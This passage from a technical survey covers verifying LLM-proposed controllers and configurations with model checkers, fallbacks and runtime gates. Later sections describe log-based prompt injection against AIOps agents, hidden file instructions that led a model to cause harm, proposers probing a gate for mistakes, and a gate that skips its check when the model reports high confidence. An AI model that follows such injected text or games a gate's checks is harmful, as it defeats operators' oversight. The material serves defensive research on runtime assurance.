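| Without repair | 85.7% | 71.8% | 56, 36 |
| Fresh attempts instead of feedback | 77.0% | 75.0% | 56, 42 |
| First answer only | 76.2% | 43.1% | 1, 1 |

On random maps, 55 further attempts without feedback raised coverage by less than one percentage point over the first answer, while feedback raised it by about 15. In the older experiments on deterministic tasks, fresh attempts often did as well as feedback. The results probably differ because the feedback here contains facts that a language model can't easily work out for itself, such as that a fifth of all runs fail from one particular state. But the models are also newer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

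On the families, fresh attempts raised coverage from 43 to 75 percent, and Arya and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for feedback only on random maps. The full method also includes fresh attempts, since it starts six or eight separate chains. The results therefore support combining fresh attempts with feedback more than they support one long conversation.

The random maps were hard. On average, the method used 55.8 of the 56 calls available in eight chains of seven rounds, so almost no chain produced a list that passed on all its training maps with a little room to spare. The search with small edits then added 5.6 percentage points on random maps and 17.6 on the families, probably because a list often narrowly missed a threshold on a single map and one extra condition was enough to fix it. With the other two language models, repair improved the test results only for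 GPT-6 Luna on the families.

In Pac-Man, the controller passed because of a model checker's calculation rather than the language model. The system also compared the list's actions with optimal ones and forbade some of the worse choices. For a game of 20 steps, this lowered the probability of being caught from 0.662 to 0.559, just under the limit.

### What people had to supply

The results depend heavily on the features, which experts wrote. The feature `risky` already captures the fact that a robot can slip sideways into trouble, and `closer` requires a program that computes shortest paths. On random maps, the features alone raised the coverage of decision trees from 1.2 to 57.7 percent, more than half of the way to Claude's 91.3 percent. Arya and colleagues wrote only one set of features per domain, so the experiments don't show how well a language model would do with a poor set. They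 plan to let language models write the features too.

People also had to supply a model of every environment, and the check assumes that the model is exact. If the robot really slips with probability 0.2 to each side instead of 0.15, a computed worst case of 0.822 is no longer reliable. All three domains are published benchmarks, and none is a running self-adaptive system. The language models may have seen these benchmarks in training, although they can't have memorised solutions in this rule language.

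The check also depends on a correct translation of the rule list into PRISM's language. Arya and colleagues tested the translation on small models, where PRISM's results agreed with those of a separate checker to within one in a million. Such tests are worthwhile because a faulty translation can invalidate a proof. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) found that their verifier had "proved" a property of 63 controllers only because it kept outdated values for code it couldn't translate.

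### When the language model itself picks each action

A language model can also act as the controller instead of writing one. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks controllers of this kind. A program describes a state in a prompt, for example a taxi's position and remaining fuel, and asks the language model for one action. It adds the states that could follow to a Markov model and repeats the process for each of them. When every reachable state has an action, the model checker Storm computes the probability of an accident, such as running out of fuel.

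The approach treats the language model as a black box, so it works for any architecture. It needs no features, and the check also covers the prompt and the program that reads the answers. But the language model has to give the same answer whenever it is given the same state, which Gross and colleagues ensure by fixing its random seed. If the seed, the prompt or the model changes, the result no longer applies. A rule list, by contrast, stays the same even if the language model that wrote it changes.

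The check is also slow and covers one environment at a time. DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, which reasons before it answers, took more than four hours on a lake with 17 states. The 20×20 maps of Arya and colleagues have thousands of states, and the model would have to answer again for every reachable state of a new map. PRISM can check a stored rule list on a new map without querying a language model.

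The five small open models that Gross and colleagues tested were poor controllers. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4×4 grid of slippery ice with four holes. Four of the models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. In the taxi task, three of the five were certain to run out of fuel.

Mistral 7B's controller got the best possible safety result on the ice, a probability of 0 of falling in, but it could not reach the goal. Its agent could reach only four cells, and any route to the goal passes through at least seven. The size of its Markov model is consistent with an agent that always tries to move up and slides along the top row. The requirement limited only accidents, so the controller met it without reaching the goal.

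Siboni and colleagues found the same gap in a more realistic setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote Python controllers for a steel mill that presses a hot slab thinner in several passes. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, proved that none of the 174 controllers ever presses the slab below its target thickness, exceeds the permitted reduction per pass or commands a negative reduction. Each property concerns a single decision, so Z3 could prove it for all valid inputs without a Markov model.

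Yet the best controller got stuck in 5 of 42 simulated tests under unusual conditions. In one of them, the slab was 5.400015 millimetres thick, the target was 2, and the mill allowed a reduction of up to 3.4. The remaining 3.400015 millimetres slightly exceeded the limit for the rule that finishes the job. Another rule then set a reduction of half a millimetre, which had no effect because the simulator only applies reductions of at least 1, so the same thing happened on every later pass. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more line in the specification would have caught this. Arya and colleagues require their robot to reach each goal, so a list that keeps it safely in a corner fails.

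### Controllers as network weights

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, returns to the approach of writing a controller once, but in an unusual format. The language model writes all the numbers in a small neural network. This is less strange than it sounds, because a few neurons can express a rule. Let relu(*z*) be *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

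relu(*fuel* − 3) − relu(*fuel* − 4)

is 1 if the fuel is at least 4 units and 0 if it is less, as long as fuel comes in whole units. Further neurons can combine several such conditions and select an action. Storm checks the finished network, and if it fails, the language model receives the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote networks for Frozen Lake, a taxi and a simple stock market. In all 18 runs, the first accepted network achieved the highest possible probability of success. In Frozen Lake, that probability was 0.822, whereas networks written by the small models of 2025 mostly steered the agent into a hole. The newer models are much larger and also had the formal model of the task in their prompt, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. But they do show that poor results from small models are weak evidence of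 what a current model can write.

The format caused most of the errors. In 40 of 95 answers, the network had the wrong shape, usually because the language model miscounted and wrote, say, 33 rows instead of 32. A rule list avoids this problem and is easier to read, so networks make sense mainly for people who already have tools for them.

In the most instructive case, a taxi must complete two jobs and never carry a passenger when it has less than 4 units of fuel. DeepSeek's first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9 percent of all states, but it met the requirement with probability 1 because its taxi never entered the states where the bad choices mattered. After DeepSeek received a list of the network's mistakes, its second network chose an optimal action in 98.4 percent of states but met the requirement with probability 0, evidently because one of the few remaining errors lay on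 the taxi's route. Counting good decisions would therefore have favoured the second network, even though it always failed. Storm's feedback led to a correct network in the next round.

Gross also tested whether the networks from the first experiment, which had learned nothing about a third job, could complete one. Four of the six taxi networks did so with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. All six had perfect results for two jobs, so the difference could be found only with a new check on the longer task.

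## Producing a replacement when no proposal passes

When every proposal has failed, the system still has to run in some configuration. The possible replacements differ mainly in how much searching they require. Checking the present configuration takes one computation, while deriving a new strategy from a large model can take many minutes. Because users are waiting, it makes sense to try the quickest option first.

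### Keeping or reusing something that passes

Changing nothing takes the least work, but it is safe only if the current configuration passes the check. In the provider example, suppose the service has been calling provider B up to twice per request. B used to charge 1 cent per call, so a request cost 1.03 cents on average and succeeded with probability 0.9991. B then raises its price to 3 cents. Requests succeed as often as before, but they now cost 3.09 cents on average, more than twice the limit of 1.5. The service violates the cost requirement while it waits for an acceptable proposal.

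Postponing a task is also a way of doing nothing. The manager that Arya and colleagues designed chooses a controller before each run of the robot. If it finds none, it postpones the run by default and records the failure. This works for a robot that can wait without missing a deadline, but not for a web shop, which can't make its customers wait.

If the current controller fails on a new map, the manager checks every other rule list in its library. For each list, it computes a margin for every requirement, which is the distance between the worst-case result and the threshold. It then picks the list whose smallest margin is largest, so a list with margins of 0.04 and 0.05 beats one with margins of 0.01 and 0.15. If even that list has a negative margin, no stored list passes.

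One such check took a median of 2.7 seconds. At that rate, checking a library of three lists takes about 8 seconds, and checking one of 50 takes more than two minutes. A manager with a large library could stop at the first list that passes, but it might miss a list that passes by a wider margin.

### Searching the possible configurations

When nothing in use or in storage passes, a synthesizer can search for a replacement without a language model. The provider example has only six combinations of provider and number of attempts, so a program can check them all and return provider A with three attempts, the only combination that passes. If several passed, it could return the cheapest.

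A complete search can also establish that no combination passes. If A's success rate dropped to 0.82, three attempts would succeed with probability 0.994, just below the required 0.995, and B would still be too expensive. All six combinations would fail, so the operator would have to accept slightly more failures with A or pay 3.09 cents per request for B. A program can make that choice at run time only if the operator has ranked the requirements beforehand.

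Checking every setting quickly becomes impractical. Gerasimou studied a foreign-exchange system that relies on several outside services. For one service, the system can switch each of three implementations on or off and try them in any of six orders, which gives 2³ × 6 = 48 settings, some of them redundant. Four such services would have 48⁴ settings, or about 5.3 million. At a tenth of a second per check, trying them all would take about six days.

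Gerasimou's program EvoChecker searches such spaces with an evolutionary algorithm. An engineer marks the parts of the Markov model that may change. For example, the line `const int n;` in the provider template would become `evolve int n [1..3];`. The engineer can also mark probabilities, such as the share of requests sent to each provider, or supply alternative versions of a whole module.

EvoChecker starts with a random set of configurations and uses a model checker to compute the reliability, cost and response time of each. It is more likely to select the better configurations, and it creates the next generation from those it selects by exchanging settings between two of them or changing a few settings at random. It also carries the best configurations over unchanged. The search ends when time runs out, when it reaches a maximum number of checks, or when the results stop improving.

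One version of EvoChecker returns a set of configurations that are good compromises, such as a cheap, slow one and a fast, expensive one, and a person chooses among them. The automated version needs the operator's priorities in advance. It starts each search from configurations that worked after recent changes, because a new problem may resemble an old one. A language model's rejected proposals might also be useful starting points. For example, the proposal to use provider A with two attempts failed, but changing one number turns it into the configuration that passes.

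The model checker has checked every configuration that EvoChecker returns, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that no configuration passes, because EvoChecker may not have tried one that does. EvoChecker also needs human preparation. *QANAD* (2024), a method for analysing activity diagrams that uses EvoChecker, still requires people to identify the changeable parameters, insert them into the model and select the objectives.

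### Synthesizing a strategy

The searches above look for one fixed configuration. When changes take time to have an effect, a system may need a sequence of actions that depends on what happens along the way. Moreno, Cámara and colleagues (2015), in *Proactive Self-Adaptation under Uncertainty*, used PRISM to compute such a strategy for the auction site RUBiS. Their Markov decision process leaves the adaptation choices open, and PRISM makes the choices that maximise expected utility over the next few minutes.

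The calculation works backwards from the last minute. The value of a state is

*V*(*s*) = maxₐ [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σₜ *P*(*s*, *a*, *t*) × *V*(*t*) ],

where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the utility earned in the present minute, and the sum averages the values of the possible next states. This is the equation for expected cost from the earlier sections, except that it now takes the best action in each state.

For example, a site has two servers and can start a third, which will be ready in a minute. Moreno and colleagues represent the forecast for the next minute by a low, a medium and a high load, with probabilities of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. The utilities in this table are invented:

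| Load in the next minute | Probability | Value with two servers | Value with three servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.185 | 50 | 40 |
| Medium | 0.630 | 60 | 55 |
| High | 0.185 | 20 | 90 |

Each value already assumes the best dimmer setting. Under high load with two servers, a dimmer of 1.0 would yield a utility of 5 and a dimmer of 0.5 would yield 20, so the table contains 20. The remaining step is to average over the loads:

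Two servers: 0.185 × 50 + 0.63 × 60 + 0.185 × 20 = 50.75

Three servers: 0.185 × 40 + 0.63 × 55 + 0.185 × 90 = 58.70

If starting the third server doesn't change the utility for the current minute, the strategy is to start it. A planner that considered only the most likely load would have kept two servers.

The system carries out only the actions for the present minute. Later ones depend on traffic that hasn't arrived yet, so it makes a new forecast and a new strategy 60 seconds later. Apart from a few outliers, each decision took less than 3 seconds. In tests with traffic from the 1998 World Cup website, the method had higher utility and fewer late responses than one that planned only a minute ahead and didn't account for how long a server takes to start. Its advantage grew as the start-up time increased from one minute to four. Moreno and colleagues ran each setting only once, on a site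 with at most three servers.

### What comes back when nothing is feasible

Maximising utility always produces a strategy, even when every option breaks a reliability requirement. Nothing in the strategy shows that it breaks the requirement, so it still has to pass the verification gate.

A system can avoid this problem by computing the highest probability of success that any strategy can achieve. If that maximum is 0.97 and the requirement is 0.995, no strategy meets the requirement on this model. The synthesizer can still supply the strategy that reaches 0.97, with its shortfall known. The warning about value iteration applies here too, so the gate should check a synthesized strategy with a sound method before the system uses it.

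A replacement is harder to produce when it must meet several requirements at once. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid collisions with probability at least 0.7, and it can take two routes. The northern route reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and avoids collisions with probability 0.6. The southern route reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and avoids collisions with probability 0.9. Each route fails one requirement. If the robot chooses its route by tossing a fair coin, it reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and avoids collisions with probability 0.75, so it meets both. A synthesizer that optimises one requirement at a time would miss this strategy.

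Arya and colleagues offer a strategy exported from PRISM as an alternative to postponing a run. PRISM can determine whether some strategy meets all of a grid world's requirements together, but it can export a strategy only when there is a single objective. The fallback therefore works for Pac-Man and the Mars rover, but not for the robot on its maps.

### A trusted controller in reserve

The methods so far start searching for a replacement after something has gone wrong. The Simplex architecture, which control engineers have long used, keeps a replacement ready. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to the problem of testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. A high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, safe controller when it detects danger.

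The safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the language model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the design to controllers built around large AI models, requires only that the safe controller can maintain or recover safety. A delivery vehicle's safe controller, for example, could do nothing except brake. It couldn't make deliveries, but engineers could verify it far more easily than a language model.

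The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. A vehicle at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose an obstacle is 45 metres away and the monitor checks twice a second. By the next check the vehicle will be 35 metres away, too close to stop, so the monitor has to switch now, although nothing has gone wrong yet. The monitor in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes this kind of prediction from a model of the system. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), safe switching depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the safe controller can recover. If they are too cautious, the system loses performance unnecessarily, and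 if they are too optimistic, the safe controller takes over too late.

For a web shop, the safe controller could be a rule that sets the dimmer to 0, which immediately turns off recommendations. In the RUBiS experiments, one server could handle 53.8 requests per second with recommendations and 921.8 without them. The rule would restore fast responses in most emergencies, but the shop would need another fallback if traffic exceeded 921.8 requests per second per server.

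### Rejection sampling with a verified fallback

A similar idea works for a single call to a language model. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) wraps each call in a *formally guarded generative model* with a contract, a formal condition that the output must meet. The wrapper samples up to *K* outputs and returns the first that passes a check against the contract. If all of them fail, it runs a fallback, a small program that doesn't use a language model. A verifier has proved in advance that the fallback meets the contract for every valid input.

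The proof that the whole wrapper meets the contract is short. Any output the wrapper returns has either passed the check or come from the fallback, and the contract holds in both cases. This is true however bad the language model is, even if someone retrains it. Without the fallback, the wrapper might reject every sample and have nothing to return. The proof assumes that the user's checking programs are correct.

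Some fallbacks repair the last rejected output. For example, if a number must lie between 1 and 3 and the model outputs 5, the fallback returns 3. Other fallbacks leave the task undone. In one application, a language model adds annotations to a program so that a verifier can prove it correct, and the contract forbids any other change. The fallback returns the original program, because the verifier has proved that an unchanged program satisfies the contract. However, a wrapper that always used this fallback would be useless because it would never add annotations.

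In the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, with *K* = 5, no output violated its contract. On DafnyBench, a set of program-verification tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with these wrappers solved 89.1 percent. The best earlier system solved 81.6 percent and broke the rule against other changes in 8.2 percent of cases. In simulated airline customer service, the small model Qwen3-8B working alone resolved only 13.2 percent of requests and broke company policy in 68.4 percent of conversations. With the wrappers, it resolved 52.6 percent and broke no policy. An existing agent that also checked every action had no violations either, but resolved only 39.4 percent. The checks account for the absence of violations, and the rest of the improvement came from a search for better agent programs.

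These contracts are deterministic, and each one holds for every valid input. A quantitative requirement is harder because the right fallback depends on current measurements. Provider A with three attempts meets both requirements as long as A charges 1 cent and succeeds at least 83 percent of the time. An engineer could prove this once and store the configuration as a fallback for those conditions. The system would need another fallback for other conditions, and no fallback can exist when no configuration is feasible.

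### Is the language model still needed?

A synthesizer, like the gate, needs a Markov model and formal requirements. If a system already has both, the language model may seem unnecessary. It clearly is in the provider example, where six quick calculations find the answer. The auction site is similar. PRISM usually found the best strategy on the model in less than half the time POLARIS took for one round of language-model reasoning, and that reasoning gave no guarantee. PLA, which scored almost as well as GPT-5 on SWIM, also comes from this line of research.

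In timings by Arya and colleagues, a language model and the surrounding search took a median of 808 seconds, more than 13 minutes, to produce a new rule list. Synthesizing a strategy for the new environment was faster at every size they timed. A system that needs one replacement as soon as possible should therefore use the synthesizer, if it can handle the system's requirements.

The case for the language model depends on reuse. A synthesized strategy works in only one environment, whereas a rule list may pass in many. On the grid worlds, synthesis took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list. Four of the 80 syntheses reached the limit of 900 seconds, so the true ratios may be higher. If generation takes *G* seconds, synthesis *S* and a check *V*, a rule list has paid for itself after

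*G* / (*S* − *V*)

environments. Arya and colleagues found that this took about nine environments on 10×10 maps, but only three on 14×14 maps, where synthesis is slower. The calculation assumes that the list passes in all of these environments.

Two more tests measured how often a manager could reuse its lists. In one, the manager started with one of three libraries, each containing three lists, and went through 36 runs on different maps. In the other, it went through 36 games of Pac-Man.

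| Test | Runs served from the library alone | Runs served with generation on | Successful generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps, library 1 | 31 of 36 | 34 of 36 | 3 of 5 |
| Maps, library 2 | 31 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 3 of 4 |
| Maps, library 3 | 30 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 3 of 4 |
| Pac-Man | 23 of 36 | 23 of 36 | 0 of 13 |

The lists written beforehand were enough for 113 to 115 of 120 further runs on randomly chosen maps, with no new generation. Generating lists at run time helped much less. Across all the map tests with generation switched on, including two longer sequences, the manager produced 12 new lists that passed, and reusing them avoided only three later generations. That is far from the break-even point, although longer sequences would give each new list more chances to be reused.

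Arya and colleagues switched off the synthesis fallback to see where generation fails. On Pac-Man, all 13 attempts at generation failed, and the manager postponed those games. With the fallback on, PRISM would have supplied a strategy for all 13, so the synthesizer was clearly the better tool for these games.

On the maps, the manager postponed one or two runs in 36, even though a strategy existed for each. The synthesizer could not have supplied a replacement, because it can't export a strategy for several joint requirements. The comparison of times on the grid worlds therefore somewhat favors synthesis, since the timed computation shows that a strategy exists but doesn't produce one the robot can use. Better software could remove this limitation.

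The size of the model is a more fundamental obstacle to synthesis. A synthesizer has to consider every action in every state, while a rule list excludes most actions and leaves a smaller model to check. For Pac-Man games of 100 steps, PRISM could not build the full model, but it could still check the language models' rule lists. Those rule lists failed the check, so the example shows only that checking can still work when the full model is too large for synthesis.

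Decision trees and reinforcement learning can also produce reusable controllers, so reuse alone doesn't justify using a language model. The reason to use one is that the language models' rule lists passed on more of the grid-world maps on average.

A learned component can also make up for errors in the model, as the learner at the street fair in L'Aquila probably did. PRISM's bibliography lists a 2016 paper by Ashutosh Pandey, Gabriel Moreno and others on hybrid planning with learning and probabilistic model checking, so the combination is not new. A synthesizer can choose only among the options in its model, but a language model could add new ones, as Li and colleagues suggest. However, the gate would have no sound basis for approving a new provider until its success rate has been measured.

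## What a passed check guarantees

With a verification gate and a verified fallback, a system executes only changes that have passed a check. Under five assumptions, every executed change provably meets the requirements, even if the language model proposes useless or malicious changes.

### The theorem and its proof

For a change *x*, let *M*(*x*) be the Markov model of the system after that change. The assumptions are:

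- The model is accurate. If *M*(*x*) meets a requirement, the real system also meets it after the change.
- The checker is sound. If the gate accepts *x*, then *M*(*x*) meets every written requirement.
- The requirements are complete. They cover everything that the operator needs.
- Execution matches the check. Apart from the fallback, the system executes only changes that the gate has accepted, exactly as the gate checked them.
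- The fallback works. It meets the requirements in every situation in which the system uses it.

**Theorem.** Every change that the system executes meets the requirements, whatever the language model outputs.

**Proof.** Take any executed change *x*. Because execution matches the check, *x* is either the fallback or an accepted proposal. The fallback meets the requirements by assumption. If *x* is an accepted proposal, then *M*(*x*) meets every written requirement because the checker is sound. The real system meets them too because the model is accurate, and there are no others because the requirements are complete. ∎

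The proof uses no assumption about the language model. It holds for a model that answers at random and for an attacker who has read the gate's source code, so an operator can install a new language model without repeating the safety argument. The gate must reject every unsafe proposal, but the theorem still holds if it also rejects some safe ones, though this is a nuisance.

However, a system's designers can easily lose the theorem's guarantee by accident. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gate that skips its check when the proposer reports high confidence. A language model could then get any change executed by reporting high confidence.

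### Assumptions that hold with some probability

In practice, some of the assumptions are only very likely to hold. Wan and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case. Let Γ be the probability that the system's estimate of its own state is wrong at any point in the run, ε*ₜ* the probability that the gate's calculation goes wrong at step *t*, and η the probability that the guarantees from design time fail, including the one for the fallback. Then

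P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ*ₜ* ε*ₜ* + η.

With invented values of Γ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, and 100 checks that each go wrong with probability 0.0001, the bound is 0.021. If the gate's calculation is deterministic and correct, the middle term is zero and the bound is 0.011, however many checks the gate performs.

These probabilities have to hold for every proposer, including one that looks for the gate's mistakes. A statistical test of one proposal at a time doesn't ensure this, because repeated tries can raise the chance that a bad proposal passes. If the test wrongly accepts a bad proposal 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of ten bad proposals passes is 40 percent if the errors are independent, 50 percent if they never coincide and 5 percent if they always do.

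The solution is to limit the probability that the set of acceptable changes contains a bad one. Wan and colleagues show that a guarantee for all proposers requires this, because a capable enough proposer will find a bad change if the set contains one. In the provider example, the gate could test all six combinations in advance, with an error probability of at most 5/6 of a percent for each. The language model could then propose changes any number of times without raising the total risk above 5 percent.

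### Safe systems that get nothing done

The theorem also holds for a system that never executes a proposal. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) asked language models to obtain confirmation and then make an authorised change to production files in a simulated file system. A filter blocked commands that could lead to irreversible harm and prompted the model for another. After blocking four commands in a row, it stopped the episode safely.

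The smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, always began with a forbidden attempt to change permissions when it ran without random sampling. It never completed the task and always ended in a safe stop. The version with 3 billion parameters made the same mistake, but after a refusal it often went back for the confirmation it had skipped. Both models were safe behind the filter, which also raised the larger model's success rate from 3.3 percent to 38.7 percent.

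*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes simulated missions in which 79 episodes had no permitted route to the goal. Even a perfect language model couldn't have succeeded in those episodes, and a correct filter had to let the mission fail. Of the 308 episodes with at least one refusal, 80.5 percent still ended in a permitted delivery, and the agent abandoned the other 60. How much work gets done after a refusal depends on the fallback.

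A gate that checks one action at a time also can't make a required later action happen. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The gate can't force the language model to send the confirmation after a payment, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks the cases in which the confirmation would have followed. Checking a whole controller avoids this problem, because its later actions are already fixed and the model checker can compute how likely the confirmation is.

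### Bad choices that pass

The language model may pick the worst of the options that pass. Suppose the operator in the provider example raises the cost limit to 3.5 cents. Provider A with three attempts still passes, at 1.11 cents per request, but so does provider B with two or three attempts, at 3.09 cents. A language model that always proposes B nearly triples the bill without breaking any requirement. An operator who wants the cheapest option needs a program that compares all of them, because checking a single proposal doesn't reveal whether a cheaper one would also pass.

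Baheri and Wei measured the gap between ordinary and worst-case behaviour on a small grid with a forbidden area. Their filter guaranteed that the probability of entering the area was at most 7.2 percent. Behind the filter, a competent controller and a random one almost never entered it in 40,000 runs each. An adversary that always took the most dangerous permitted action entered it in 1 percent of runs. That is well within the guarantee, but an operator should ask whether a 7.2 percent chance of entry would be acceptable, not only whether the usual rate would be.

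The theorem covers only requirements that someone wrote down. Suppose the requests in the provider example are card payments, and in a third of provider A's failures the payment goes through but the reply gets lost. The service then tries again and charges the customer twice. With three attempts, this happens to about 3.5 percent of customers. The configuration still passes because the requirements cover only success and cost. The success requirement makes the problem worse, since it rules out making only one attempt, which would never charge anyone twice.

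### Several events and many episodes

A controller can meet several probability requirements and still rarely have a run in which everything goes well. Suppose a robot reaches its goal with probability 0.8 and avoids collisions with probability 0.8. In 100 typical runs, 20 miss the goal and 20 include a collision. If these are different runs, only 60 are free of both problems. In general,

P(*A* and *B*) ≥ P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1,

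which gives 0.6 here. If the two events are independent, the probability is 0.64, but the separate checks don't establish independence.

Each requirement limits only one kind of failure, so the guaranteed probability of a run without any failure falls quickly as requirements are added. Under the rule lists of Arya and colleagues, the robot may miss each of three goals with probability up to 0.2 and collide on each of three legs with probability up to 0.3. These permitted probabilities add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the thresholds alone don't guarantee that the robot will ever complete a run without any failure.

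An operator who cares about the combination should write it as one requirement:

`P>=0.8 [ !"collision" U "goal" ]`

"With probability at least 0.8, the robot reaches the goal without colliding first."

Repetition has a similar effect. If a controller succeeds with probability 0.99 in each episode, the probability that it succeeds in 100 independent episodes is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To have a 0.99 probability of succeeding in all of 100 independent episodes, a system needs a success probability of about 0.9999 in each. If the episodes are not independent, a success probability of 0.99 in each is compatible with very different results for the whole series. The probability that all 100 succeed is 0 if exactly one in every hundred fails, and 0.99 if they always succeed or fail together. A threshold therefore needs a stated period, such as one request, one mission or one year.

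### Harm during the switch

Two configurations can each pass while the switch between them causes failures. Suppose a web shop runs on two servers in one data centre, and the language model proposes moving it to two in another. Both configurations meet every requirement. But if the system shuts down the old servers first, the shop is offline while the new ones start. With SWIM's start-up time of 60 seconds and 50 requests per second, each move loses 3,000 requests. Seven moves a day would lose 21,000 of the day's 4.32 million requests, nearly all of the failures that a success requirement of 0.995 permits.

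The order of the steps matters even in small changes. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called ENTRUST and tests it on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. The vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres and use at most 120 joules for them. At first it travels at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on. Then sensor 3 slows from four measurements per second to one. The model checker PRISM checks 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, and the controller picks the best one that passes, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.

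The controller switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off, and then adjusts the speed. Between the first two steps, all three sensors are on, which would break the energy limit if it continued. Switching sensor 3 off first would leave only sensor 2, which can take at most 14 measurements while the vehicle travels 10 metres. Neither state lasts long enough to do much harm here. But the Markov model counts only the energy used to switch sensors on and off, and otherwise treats each configuration as if it were already in place, so the check would not reveal a transition that did serious harm.

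Engineers can cover the switch by adding the intermediate configurations to the model as states, along with how long each one lasts. The check then applies to the whole sequence of steps. For the web shop, the plan that shuts down the old servers first would fail, and the one that waits for the new servers would pass.

### Manipulated logs

A language model that manages a running system reads the system's logs, which outsiders can influence because many services log parts of the requests they receive. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, showed that an attacker with no special access can use this to steer language-model agents toward harmful repairs. The theorem covers this attack because it holds whatever the model outputs, so the attacker can cause only changes that pass the check.

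In the file-system experiment by Baheri and Wei, a file contained a hidden instruction to do harm in 39 of the 150 episodes for each model. Without the filter, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did the harm in 31 of those 39 episodes. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes across seven controllers ended in harm. The Qwen2.5 model completed its task as often with the filter as without it, because the filter blocked only the commands that the attack had caused. With 150 episodes per controller, the true rate of harm for any one controller could be as high as 2 percent.

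An attacker can also benefit when the language model proposes no change. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studies language models that analyse security logs, lists a recommendation to take no action among the outcomes an attacker might want. The gate then has no proposal to reject, so the system should check its current configuration on every pass through the loop.

The protection fails if the manipulated data also feed the checked model. Suppose provider A's success rate drops to 0.80, but someone alters the records so that the monitor still reports 0.90. The gate computes a success probability of 0.999 for three attempts and approves them. The true probability is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, which is below the required 0.995. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (2021) analyses this kind of attack, in which an adversary changes some of the probabilities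 in a Markov model.

A stricter gate doesn't help if the attacker can make a bad situation look exactly like a good one. Wan and colleagues prove that

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1,

where *α* is the probability that the gate accepts a change in a situation where it is unsafe, *β* is the probability that it rejects the same change in a situation where it is safe, and *δ* measures how well the available data distinguish the two situations. With perfect manipulation, *δ* is 0. A gate that accepts the unsafe change at most 1 percent of the time must then reject the safe one at least 99 percent of the time.

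The better defence is data that the attacker can't alter. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that the layers of a safety system use partly independent evidence, since a planner and its model of the world may share an error. A monitor could, for example, send its own test requests to provider A and count the successful replies. Pasquini and colleagues propose filtering the logs before the language model reads them, to remove text that outsiders may have written. In their tests, this blocked the attacks without making the agents less effective. Filtering protects the language model's input but not the numbers that go into the Markov model, which need separate protection.

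### Recording the assumptions in an assurance case

In industries such as aviation and nuclear energy, engineers record arguments of this kind in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence such as a test report or a proof. Engineers also include their assumptions, so a reviewer can challenge each one.

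Self-adaptive software doesn't fit easily into this practice, because its configuration may change within an hour of the engineers' assessment. ENTRUST therefore leaves the assurance case partly blank. Its main claim is that the system meets its requirements at all times. One branch of the argument covers the present configuration, and another covers the controller's ability to find and carry out a new one when conditions change. Before release, engineers fill in the evidence that doesn't depend on the configuration. For example, they use UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing rules, to prove that the controller never gets stuck. The system fills in the rest while it runs.

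On the underwater vehicle, the evidence for the measurement requirement is PRISM's result for the current sensors and speed. When sensor 3 slows down, the controller replaces the result for sensors 2 and 3 with the one for sensors 1 and 2. It keeps the earlier results so an auditor can see why the vehicle was in a given configuration. If no configuration passes, or if the analysis takes longer than two seconds, the vehicle stops. When PRISM finds that stopping was the only option, the controller stores the evidence for that too.

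ENTRUST treats the theorem's five assumptions quite differently:

| Assumption | Support in ENTRUST |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | Established modelling methods, with values that the sensors update at run time |
| Sound checker | Tests and the long track record of PRISM and UPPAAL |
| Complete requirements | None; a matter for the assurance case of the whole system |
| Execution matches the check | Proof that the controller carries out every plan; none that the vehicle obeys the commands correctly |
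| Working fallback | Proof that the controller selects a speed of zero after two seconds without a result |

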